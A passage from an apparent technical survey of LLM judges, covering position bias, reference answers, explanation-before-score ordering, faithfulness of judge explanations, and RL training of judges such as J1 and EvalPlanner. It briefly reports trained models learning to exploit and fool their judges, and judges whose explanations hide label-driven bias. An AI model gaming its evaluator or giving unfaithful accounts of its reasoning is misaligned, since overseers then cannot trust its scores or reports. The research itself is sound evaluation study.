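| Starting model | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.9% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| J4R | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| J4R, combined term only | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |

J4R did best on every measure and took half as long to train as GRPO with both orders. On JudgeBench, its position-consistent accuracy was almost five points higher than the best GRPO run's. But comparing the two orders is not enough by itself, since the version with only the combined term hardly improved on the starting model.

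The method also seems to need large groups of judgments. With 16 or 24 judgments per pair instead of 32, accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was about 41%, no better than ordinary GRPO with 32. Training only on reasoning questions also lowered accuracy on a test of helpfulness and safety, from 83.3% to 77.8%.

### Position bias in current judges

Stronger models have reduced position bias but not eliminated it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general models available by April 2026. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half. On MT-Bench, this distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. When there are no ties, the distance is half the delta bias, so Qwen's figure corresponds to a delta bias of about 38 points. The plain 7B JudgeLM's was 13 points,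 measured on different pairs.

Qwen's result is worrying because many developers now build judges on Qwen3 models. Its verdicts were also almost perfectly repeatable, so running it several times in the same order would not have exposed the problem.

Models usually change their verdicts more often when the answers are swapped in harder pairs. In the 16 models that Norman and colleagues tested for this, the median share of changed verdicts was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The share rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in seven of the 21 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so those seven may change fewer verdicts in normal use.

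Training a model to judge doesn't guarantee that its verdicts will be independent of answer order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several trained judges with the answers in different orders. On one set of instruction-following questions, RRM-7B scored 75.8% or 29.6%, depending on the order. RM-R1-7B varied by about 12 points on another set. A high score from a single fixed order may therefore depend largely on where the benchmark places the better answers.

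## Judging with and without a reference answer

A reference answer can give a judge facts it lacks, or set the standard by which the user wants the answers compared. Zhu and colleagues give an example of each.

In the first example, the question is which of seven companies mainly make cloud software and which make semiconductors. Answer 1 sorts most of them correctly, but it puts Google among the chipmakers, leaves out Zscaler and includes a stray sentence that calls Intel and AMD cloud-software companies. Answer 2 contains only that sentence. Without a reference, a version of JudgeLM scored the answers 2 and 8. Given a reference that sorts all seven companies, a version trained to use references scored them 8 and 3.

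Zhu and colleagues call the first result "knowledge bias" and attribute it to a gap in what the model had learned. But the model's explanation classes Intel and AMD as cloud-software companies when praising answer 2 and not when criticising answer 1, so the model may have learned the fact and failed to use it. With the reference answer, the model reached the right verdict, but its explanation still wrongly credited answer 1 with classifying Zscaler.

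The second example is a riddle that asks how many birds are left in a tree if there are five and someone shoots one. When the reference answer was four, JudgeLM gave 10 to the answer "four" and 1 to the answer "none". When the reference was that the noise scared the others away, it gave 3 to "four" and 10 to "none". Changing the reference let the user change the judge's standard without further training.

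### Training with references

Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM to use references on judgments that GPT-4 had made with a reference in the prompt. They tested the effect on the 7B model with 3,500 examples. The last two rows of the table show reference drop, which mixes examples with and without references.

| Training | Testing | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second |
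|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No references | 75.87% | 73.45% | 19.83% | 6.72% |
| References | References | 80.15% | 81.23% | 11.55% | 7.22% |
| No references | References | 73.09% | 67.75% | 29.44% | 2.81% |
| References | No references | 75.69% | 73.40% | 20.89% | 5.71% |
| Reference drop | No references | 76.86% | 77.13% | 17.30% | 5.57% |
| Reference drop | References | 80.35% | 81.24% | 11.48% | 7.28% |

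With references in both training and testing, agreement rose by 4.3 points and consistency by 7.8. Part of this gain may come from the judge recognising the reference as one of the answers it is comparing. The pool of 12 candidate answers included the reference, so it is one of the two answers in about a sixth of the pairs, unless Zhu and colleagues removed those pairs. The two agreement figures may also measure slightly different things, if the labels were GPT-4's judgments with references in one test and without them in the other.

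A reference answer helps less as the judge gets larger. In the finished JudgeLM models, adding a reference at test time raised agreement from 81.1% to 84.1% at 7B, from 84.3% to 85.5% at 13B and from 89.0% to 89.3% at 33B. One would expect this if larger models already know more of the facts.

### Why an unfamiliar reference can hurt

The third row of the table shows that the model trained without references did worse when given one, even though the prompt contained more information. It changed its verdict on almost a third of the pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and nine in ten of those changes favoured the first answer.

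Zhu and colleagues call this "format bias". In their example, the task is to write a sentence describing the Mona Lisa. Answer 1 repeats itself and then gives advice about pets, while answer 2 is a short sentence naming the painter. The judge trained without references scored them 4 and 7 when it had no reference. When it had one, it scored them 8 and 2 and no longer mentioned the pets.

They hypothesize that training without references makes the judge rely on what it already knows, while training with them makes it rely on outside information, but they did not test this directly. The measurements hardly support their claim that the bias occurs in both directions. The model trained with references and tested without them reached 75.69%, practically the same as the model trained and tested without them.

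Other judges also did worse with references on the same validation questions. PandaLM's agreement fell from 68.6% to 63.8% and its consistency from 74.8% to 55.4%. GPT-3.5's agreement fell from 73.8% to 71.5%, although nobody had fine-tuned it to judge in either format, so a habit learned in fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. Weaker models may have trouble with a prompt that contains a third answer-like text, or judges that use references poorly may find it harder to match labels based on them. Replacing the reference with irrelevant text would help separate these explanations.

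### Reference drop

Reference drop lets one model learn to judge both with and without a reference answer by randomly replacing training examples that have a reference with versions that don't. Each replacement includes GPT-4's judgment for that version, so the model doesn't learn to cite a reference that isn't in its input. With a drop probability of 0.5, about 1,750 of 3,500 examples would keep their references.

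The resulting model scored 76.86% without references and 80.35% with them, slightly above the specialised model in each case. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the 7B model lost nothing by learning both formats. The clearest gain was in consistency without references, which rose from 73.5% to 77.1%. On the Mona Lisa question, the model scored the two answers 4 and 6 both with and without the reference.

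### References hidden in longer text

In practice, the right answer may be part of a longer document rather than a separate reference. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by inserting each reference into a randomly chosen, unrelated paragraph and giving the whole text to the fine-tuned 33B model, which had not been trained on such text. Agreement fell from 89.32% with the reference alone to 87.78% with a 50-word paragraph, 86.77% with 200 words and 85.59% with 400. Consistency fell from 92.4% to 89.0%, and bias toward the second answer rose from 4.0% to 8.0%.

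They take this as a promising sign that JudgeLM can find the answer in the text. However, the same model reached 89.03% with no reference, so even the shortest paragraph seems to have lowered the score. Different labels for the two formats could again make the comparison less reliable. They did not include a control paragraph without the reference, which would have shown whether the judge was finding the answer or mostly ignoring the text.

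### Who writes the reference, and is it right?

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how the source of a reference answer affects judging. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question, and human annotators marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with each pair shown in both orders.

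The table gives their agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and questions it had got wrong. "Own" means the judge wrote the reference.

| Judge | Answered correctly: none | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: none | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
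| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A human reference answer helped every judge, especially on questions the judge could not answer. A judge's own answer helped when it was right, but did nothing or made things worse when it was wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found the same pattern. Judges that first wrote their own answer became much better at spotting wrong answers if theirs was right, and less accurate if it was not. A developer usually doesn't know which questions the judge can answer correctly.

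The human references seem to have worked mainly because they were correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had checked them, and the margins of error overlap. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference. An irrelevant reference, taken from another question, did not hurt these general models (0.50), but human references that the researchers had edited to be subtly wrong lowered kappa to 0.21.

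Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4-written references that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They advise having people check model-written references, which takes less work than writing new ones. But checking doesn't remove every problem, since judges were also more lenient toward their own answers when they had written the reference. By the same logic, a reference from GPT-4 might bias a judge toward models trained on GPT-4's answers.

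### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge doesn't always follow a reference that conflicts with what it has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by replacing correct references with wrong ones. In a question about a goalkeeper, the reference Gianluigi Buffon might be replaced with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, a name drawn at random from the same dataset. The judge then graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. It was supposed to accept whichever agreed with the reference in the prompt.

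With a replaced reference, a judge that rejects everything scores 50%, and one that ignores the reference and goes by the facts scores close to 0%. These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
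| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges often rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference. Accuracy usually dropped less when the replacement was plausible, and the drop almost vanished when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. Larger models were no more likely to follow the reference than smaller ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that all 13 judges they tested are vulnerable. That seems too strong for GPT-5, whose accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

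A firmer instruction in the prompt to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's drop on these questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on cases where the reference contradicts what the model learned in training. JudgeLM's bird riddle is one such case, but a single example doesn't show how reliably a fine-tuned judge would follow the reference. Lee and colleagues tested only pointwise judging of factual questions.

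Whether a judge is wrong to overrule the reference depends on what the reference is for. If the reference contains a mistake, a judge that overrules it reaches the right verdict, and Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges do this. But if the reference gives a fact that changed after the judge's training, or a standard that the user has chosen, overruling it defeats its purpose.

### Incomplete references and several good answers

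A correct reference can leave out other correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared reference-based judging with human labels on 624 answers. The judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. On 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

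A concise answer key may have a similar effect. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) compared human and model grades for 989 essay answers to questions from the CFA exam for investment professionals. The human graders gave 5.6 points more on average than the model did. One suggested reason is that the answer key was more concise than the essays, but the prompt also told the model to grade strictly, so the effect of the key alone is unknown.

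For creative tasks, a single reference answer can mislead the judge. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to judge several kinds of text and measured the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between its scores and human ratings. Human-written references raised the correlation for translations from 0.31 to 0.36 but lowered it for story endings from 0.26 to 0.09, perhaps because good endings to a story vary more than translations of a sentence.

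Their remedy is to write a reference that resembles the answers under comparison. A model picks one of the two answers at random and improves it, using the other as a guide, and the judge receives the result as the reference. In one example, the task was to put the words "happy" and "joyful" in the correct word group, and the two answers were "Happy -> Emotions" and "Emotions". When the reference was GPT-4's own answer, that the words are synonyms, the judge faulted both answers for not mentioning synonyms and picked the first. When the reference was the revised answer, "Emotions", the judge picked the second, which covers both words.

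Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of reference on three collections of answer pairs. They trained the Llama judge on 9,800 examples and prompted GPT-4 without training it. The figures are average accuracies.

| Reference | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama's direct answer | 65.1% | not reported |
| GPT-4's direct answer | 68.8% | 76.4% |
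| Answer revised by Llama | 65.9% | not reported |
| Answer revised by GPT-4 | 70.4% | 78.1% |

For the small judge, most of the gain came from having any reference, and revising the reference added only about one or two points. Even this small gain is uncertain for Llama's revisions, because their scores in another comparison in the paper average 63.6%, below the direct answers. References also made the small judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. On MT-Bench, swapping the order changed its verdict on 49.1% of pairs without a reference, 22.8% with a direct answer as the reference and 20.5% with a revised one.

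The direct answer is also cheaper. A developer can write and check one reference per question and reuse it for every pair of models, whereas a revised reference is specific to one pair. If GPT-4 has to revise an answer for each comparison, a cheap local judge loses much of its appeal.

### When to supply a reference

A reference is worth supplying if the question has a definite answer or the user has a particular standard in mind, provided that someone has checked the reference and the judge has learned to use one. An unchecked reference may help or hurt the judgment, and for stories, travel posts and other tasks with many good answers, it is usually safer to leave the reference out. Developers can make this choice for each question if the judge was trained with reference drop. If there is time to check only some references, it is best to start with questions the judge probably can't answer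 itself, such as those where its answers differ from one attempt to the next.

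## Explanations before the score, after it, or not at all

A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. A judge that writes "8 6" and then explains itself has therefore settled its verdict before the explanation begins. If x is the prompt, s the scores and e the explanation, the probability of the whole output is

- P(s | x) · P(e | x, s) in score-first output;
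- P(e | x) · P(s | x, e) in explanation-first output.

In the first formula, the probability of the scores does not depend on the explanation e, so a program can stop the model after the first line and get the same scores as with a full explanation.

In the second formula, the scores depend on which explanation the model writes. Suppose the worse answer contains a factual error, and a judge mentions it in 60% of its explanations. The judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when it mentions the error and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Overall, it is right in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 73% of cases. Explaining first helps if the same judge would be right less often without explaining first, and it does harm if the explanations tend to praise the wrong things.

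However, an explanation that comes after the scores can still affect them through training. The same weights produce both, so learning to write explanations changes the weights that produce the scores. A judge trained on scores and explanations may therefore score differently from one trained on scores alone, even if generation always stops before the explanation is complete.

### JudgeLM in both orders

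Zhu and colleagues trained the 7B JudgeLM on 3,500 examples in each order and tested both versions on their 5,000 validation pairs.

| | Score-first | Explanation-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.87% | 75.54% |
| Consistency | 73.45% | 74.39% |
| Bias toward first | 19.83% | 15.05% |
| Bias toward second | 6.72% | 10.56% |
| Delta bias | 13.11 | 4.50 |

The difference in agreement is about 16 pairs, which is too small to mean anything. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explaining first can alleviate position bias, and delta bias did fall from 13.11 to 4.50, but consistency rose by less than one point. The judge still changed its verdict on about a quarter of the pairs when the answers were swapped, though the changes favoured the two positions more equally. This would help a developer who always puts the new model's answer first, because the new model would get a smaller unearned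 advantage, but it would do little for one who already randomises the order.

The experiment is a weak test of explaining first. The training set was small, and GPT-4 was instructed to give the scores first, so its explanations justify scores it had already written. They also tend to open with the conclusion. One begins by saying that the losing answer is not helpful, relevant or accurate. If the explanation-first JudgeLM learned from the same texts with the order reversed, it would usually settle on a verdict in its first sentence, with little reasoning beforehand. A better test would use a teacher model that had worked through the answers before scoring them.

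There is some evidence that it matters whether the teacher writes its reasoning before or after it has a rating. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a model's written reasoning to draft clearer grading instructions for four large commercial and open models. The model reasoned before choosing a rating in one version, while in the other it was given the human rating and explained how someone might have arrived at it. The table shows the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the four models' ratings and people's.

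| Task | Original instructions | From reasoning before the rating | From explanations after the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement of short stories | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.330 |
| Correctness of chatbot answers | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.376 |
| Consistency of news summaries | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.172 |

Reasoning written before the rating was more useful than explanations written after it on two of the three tasks. Explanations written afterwards still improved on the original instructions, so they have some value as training material. However, this experiment changed only the prompts, and the effect on fine-tuning could be different.

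### What an explanation costs

Since agreement was about equal, Zhu and colleagues chose to put the score first so that the explanation would be optional. Their timings for 5,000 pairs with the 7B model show how much time skipping the explanation saves.

| | Scores and explanation | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 processor | 6 h 40 min | 24 min |
| Eight A100 processors | 50 min | 3 min |

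The fastest setting is reportedly 133 times faster than the slowest. Skipping the explanations makes judging about 17 times faster, and using eight processors makes it another 8 times faster. Only skipping the explanations reduces computation, because eight processors working for 3 minutes do as much as one working for 24. On one processor, a pair takes 4.8 seconds with an explanation and 0.3 seconds without. An explanation-first judge always takes the longer time, since it has to write the explanation before it reaches the scores.

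Newer results suggest that explanations are more useful and require less computation than earlier results indicated. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) with and without reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 10 points and used less than twice the computation. Putting worked examples in the prompt instead brought modest gains and used more than eight times the computation.

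The factor of two is compatible with JudgeLM's factor of 17 because the first is a ratio of arithmetic operations and the second is a ratio of minutes. A processor can read all the tokens of a long prompt at once but has to write its output one token at a time, so reasoning can add much more to the waiting time than to the number of operations.

The accuracy gain is also larger than any in JudgeLM's comparison. The most likely reason is that Qwen 3 models had already learned to reason at length before answering, whereas JudgeLM learned from short justifications. The benefit of explaining first seems to depend on whether the model uses the explanation to work out its judgment.

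### Learning from explanations

The best-known evidence that explanations improve a judge's training comes from PandaLM, which reached 59.26% accuracy when trained with explanations and 47.25% when trained on verdicts alone. A model could also score 47.25% by always choosing response 2.

The other published figures allow a more exact guess at what happened. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.4505 and an F1 score of 0.3152 for the label-only model. If these are averages over the three verdicts, weighted by how common each verdict is, a model would match all four published figures to the last digit by choosing response 2 on 985 pairs, response 1 on 13 (7 of them correctly) and a tie on one (incorrectly). Other combinations may also fit, but a model that had learned to compare answers would be very unlikely to produce figures like these.

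This inference depends on how Wang and colleagues scored the model. In their main tests, a verdict that changed with the order of the responses counted as a tie, so a model that always chose response 2 would have tied on every pair and scored 10.5%. The inference holds only if they ran the label-only model in a single order. If it does hold, the 12-point gap shows that one training run failed, and we can't use it to estimate how much reasons and references help a run that succeeds.

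A more careful experiment does find a benefit from training on explanations. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations on naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Three other models supplied 12 ratings and explanations for each conversation. Some versions of Mistral-7B were trained on the average rating alone, and others on the average rating and a merged explanation. The version trained with explanations had a lower test loss, measured only on the ratings, in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three criteria.

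To see what the explanations contributed, Shah and colleagues also replaced them with random words. The table shows the error for naturalness after training on a mix of the six datasets, averaged here over seven test sets.

| Text that accompanied the rating in training | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
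| Random words from explanations with the same rating | 0.0150 |
| The real explanations | 0.0124 |

Random words taken from the explanations gave almost half the benefit of the real text, although they contain no argument. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text works as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training ratings too closely. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, while those trained with explanations stayed stable. This is consistent with how the loss is calculated, because the scores carry little weight in it when a long explanation follows them. That low weight looked like a drawback in JudgeLM's training, but it may also keep a judge with few training examples from memorising them.

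Most of the gain came from the first 25 to 50 words of each explanation, probably because the explanations opened with an overall assessment. A developer training a score-first judge could therefore cut the teacher's explanations to a sentence or two and save much of the training cost.

The evidence is limited because the judging was pointwise, most of the test ratings came from the same three models as the training ratings, and Shah and colleagues do not say whether the rating came before or after the explanation. On one test set, where two human experts fully agreed on the ratings, explanations cut the error of the model trained on mixed data by 33% for naturalness and 26% for staying on topic, but by only 3% for comprehensiveness.

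Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning that definitely comes before the score. They took items with human ratings, had a large reasoning model judge each one 16 times, and kept the first piece of reasoning that ended in the human rating. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the reasoning and then the rating. Its average rank correlation with human ratings over eight tasks rose from 0.197 to 0.281. A version trained on ratings alone reached 0.191, slightly below the model before fine-tuning.

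Reasoning helped most with chatbot answers, where the correlation for helpfulness was 0.264 with reasoning and 0.072 without it. For the engagement of short stories, however, training with reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.275 to 0.048. The comparison somewhat favours reasoning because the starting model had already learned to reason before answering. Training on bare ratings removed that habit, which may well give worse results than starting with a model that never had it.

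### Does the explanation give the real reasons?

An explanation is faithful if it names what led the judge to its verdict, whether or not it is true or persuasive. An explanation written after the scores can be faithful, because the model may have weighed the same points while computing them, but nothing in the process ensures it. Zhu and colleagues say that in the contradictory flower judgments, the model writes reasons to make its scores look reasonable.

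JudgeLM's other explanations support this. In the riddle about the shot bird, the judge followed the reference answer, which was that no birds were left, and gave the answer "four" 3 out of 10. Its explanation calls "four" incorrect but then argues for it, saying that "there would be four birds left on the tree, not five".

Some of the confusion may come from the training data. Zhu and colleagues illustrate swap augmentation with a task to make an acronym from the letters ABCDEF, where the weak answer is "FIDE". After the swap, "FIDE" belongs to Assistant 2, but the explanation still credits it to Assistant 1 in one place. The judge trained with swap augmentation mixed up the two assistants in the same way when it explained its verdict on the flower lists. If many swapped explanations had this flaw, the judge learned to write muddled explanations alongside correct scores. An easy fix would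 be to check that every reference to an answer has changed.

JudgeLM can also answer questions about its verdicts. When asked why an answer had received a 7 and not a 10, it replied that the answer could have been more detailed. The model generated this reply as a plausible continuation of the conversation, not as a recollection of how it chose the score, and it would probably have produced a reason for a 6 or an 8 as well.

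Contradictions show that an explanation is bad, but an explanation without them can still leave out the real reason for the verdict. To test for this, researchers add a detail that should not matter and see whether it changes the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers without altering their text. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's. Their justifications never mentioned the labels. They therefore omitted a cause wherever the label changed the verdict, but on other pairs the label may have had no influence to report.

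*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the test to more models. The open ones (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) occasionally mentioned the label. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned it less often but were no less biased. A label, or an answer's length or position, may therefore have influenced a judge's decision even if its explanation doesn't mention it.

Putting the evidence first can make a verdict harder to push around. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the fair verdict was a tie. The judges saw labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from an older program. The labels were wrong, and the researchers then revealed the "true" ones. They compared three prompts:

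- a direct verdict with a short explanation;
- the same, with an instruction to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency;
- notes on the four criteria with supporting quotations, followed by scores based only on the notes and then the verdict.

| | Direct verdict | Criteria listed | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
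| Shift toward a summary padded with redundant text | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Tapwal and colleagues present the middle column as reasoning before deciding, but the output format in their published prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. Listing criteria did not help much with labels and made the judges more easily swayed by padding. Writing down the evidence before the verdict seems to have helped.

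The method itself produces part of the result in the first row, because the judge may not edit its notes after the labels change. The padding test has no such step, so it is better evidence. The experiment covers only prompted judges and summaries, and Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error. Their figures for how much the explanations changed are also hard to interpret. When the labels changed but the verdict did not, the average distance between the two explanations was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 would normally mean that two texts have nothing in common. These figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

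Explaining before scoring does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, because a model can lean toward an answer while reading the prompt and then write an explanation that supports it. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) stress that a correct verdict can come with an unsound justification, and they use the quality of the justification as a training signal. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) and *R-Align* (2026) make the same point and reward the reasons as well as the verdict.

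### Which order for which use

A developer has to choose the order of score and explanation before training, because a tuned judge may keep the order it learned even if the prompt asks for another. For large numbers of routine comparisons, such as choosing between training settings, score-first output is better. The program can stop the output after the scores and later request explanations for the few pairs someone wants to inspect, without changing the verdicts. Training such a judge on short explanations is still worthwhile.

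Score-first output also suits methods that use the judge's probabilities, such as averaging over possible scores. Once the judge has written an explanation that favors one answer, the probabilities it assigns to the scores likely reflect that explanation more than any remaining uncertainty.

Putting the explanation before the score makes sense when the judge has to work something out, as with a maths solution or a long list of constraints, and when the base model already reasons well. It takes more time on every pair, so a developer should first check on labelled pairs that it improves accuracy. It may also be worth the extra time when the judge's verdicts are used to train another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reasoning judges produced better models than non-reasoning judges, provided the reasoning judges had learned from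 a stronger judge's reasoning and reasoned at sufficient length. But the models trained this way could learn to exploit the judge, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama found patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

When a person has to review the verdicts, the explanation should come first and quote the passages it relies on. The reviewer can then check whether an answer contains the error the judge describes. This check is useful even if the error did not decide the verdict.

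## Training the reasoning with rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a judge to imitate its teacher's writing rather than to pick the better answer. The verdict contributes so little to the loss that a model can get it wrong and still achieve a low loss. The model also learns only to continue text written by the teacher. When it later judges by itself, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, which it was not trained to do.

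When the better answer in a pair is known, training can instead reward the judge's own reasoning whenever it ends in the right verdict, so nobody has to supply an example explanation.

### Keeping reasoning that ends correctly

The simplest version is filtered self-training. *Self-Taught Evaluators* and FARE use this method, which trains the model by supervised fine-tuning on only those of its own judgments that reached the right verdict.

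The filter keeps lucky guesses along with well-reasoned judgments. Suppose a judge spots the decisive flaw in 60% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. It is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of the judgments that pass the filter are lucky guesses. Filtering also discards the wrong judgments, from which the model could learn what to avoid.

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, use both kinds. Their judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for evaluating answers to the question, carries out the plan on the two answers and gives a verdict. For each training pair, the model writes five plans without seeing the answers, then carries out each plan eight times, four in each order of the answers. That makes 40 judgments per pair. The model first has supervised training on correct judgments, then direct preference optimisation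 (DPO) on couples of one correct and one incorrect judgment. The DPO loss for a couple is

−log σ(β[log(P(good)/P₀(good)) − log(P(bad)/P₀(bad))]),

where P is the probability under the current model, P₀ the probability before this stage, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β a constant. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the good judgment and halving that of the bad one lowers it to 0.63.

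In the published formula, the two judgments in each pair share the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the loss. This stage therefore directly trains only the execution and the verdict, although Saha and colleagues say it also improves the plans.

They measured what each stage adds by training Llama 3.1 70B on 2,500 maths pairs:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0% |
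| Verdicts only | 86.2% |
| Self-written reasoning with correct verdicts | 86.8% |
| The same, then DPO | 90.5% |

Training on filtered reasoning was barely better than training on bare verdicts, and most of the gain came from contrasting good judgments with bad ones. Fresh judgments also seem to matter. One round of DPO on all 22,000 pairs gave 92.5%, hardly more than the 92.3% from one round on 5,000. The model trained on 5,000 pairs then wrote new judgments for the other 17,000, and a second round on these raised the score to 93.9%.

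The plans work best when the model chooses their form. Supervised training with free-form plans gave the 86.8% in the table, but when every plan had to be a list of criteria the score was 83.9%, no better than the untrained model's.

A program that checks only the verdict will not detect flaws in the reasoning behind it, as one of Saha and colleagues' examples shows. The question asks for the name and type of a restaurant, which a text describes as a French pub called The Phoenix. Answer A adds the location and price, which the question didn't ask for, and answer B gives only "The Phoenix" and "pub". EvalPlanner rightly picks B because A contains extra items. But its plan had set "French pub" as the correct type, so it also faults both answers for leaving out "French", which is a doubtful complaint.

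### GRPO, and how J1 uses it

J1 has the judge write new judgments throughout training, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) on the same 22,000 constructed pairs as EvalPlanner. Each judgment receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, which J4R also builds on, calculates a judgment's advantage by subtracting its group's mean reward from its own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in judgments with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.

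Take a group of eight judgments, six of them correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. The advantages always add up to zero, so the rarer outcome has the larger effect per judgment:

| Correct out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
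|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Older methods train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. But a group gives no training signal when its verdicts are all right or all wrong. J1's groups have only five judgments. On a pair that the judge gets right 80% of the time, all five are right in about a third of groups. With eight judgments per group, all eight would be right in about a sixth.

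Two safeguards limit each change to the model. GRPO caps the reward for changing a token's probability from what it was when the model wrote the judgment. With a cap of 20%, if a token in a good judgment started at a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 brings no further reward. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Whitehouse and colleagues kept a small penalty for the 8-billion-parameter J1 but removed it for the 70-billion-parameter one so that the larger model could explore more.

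### J1 against its rivals

The table compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, with judges built on Llama 3.3 70B. The second row is Llama after supervised training on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. All figures are percentages, and those for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are position-consistent accuracy.

| | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
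|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
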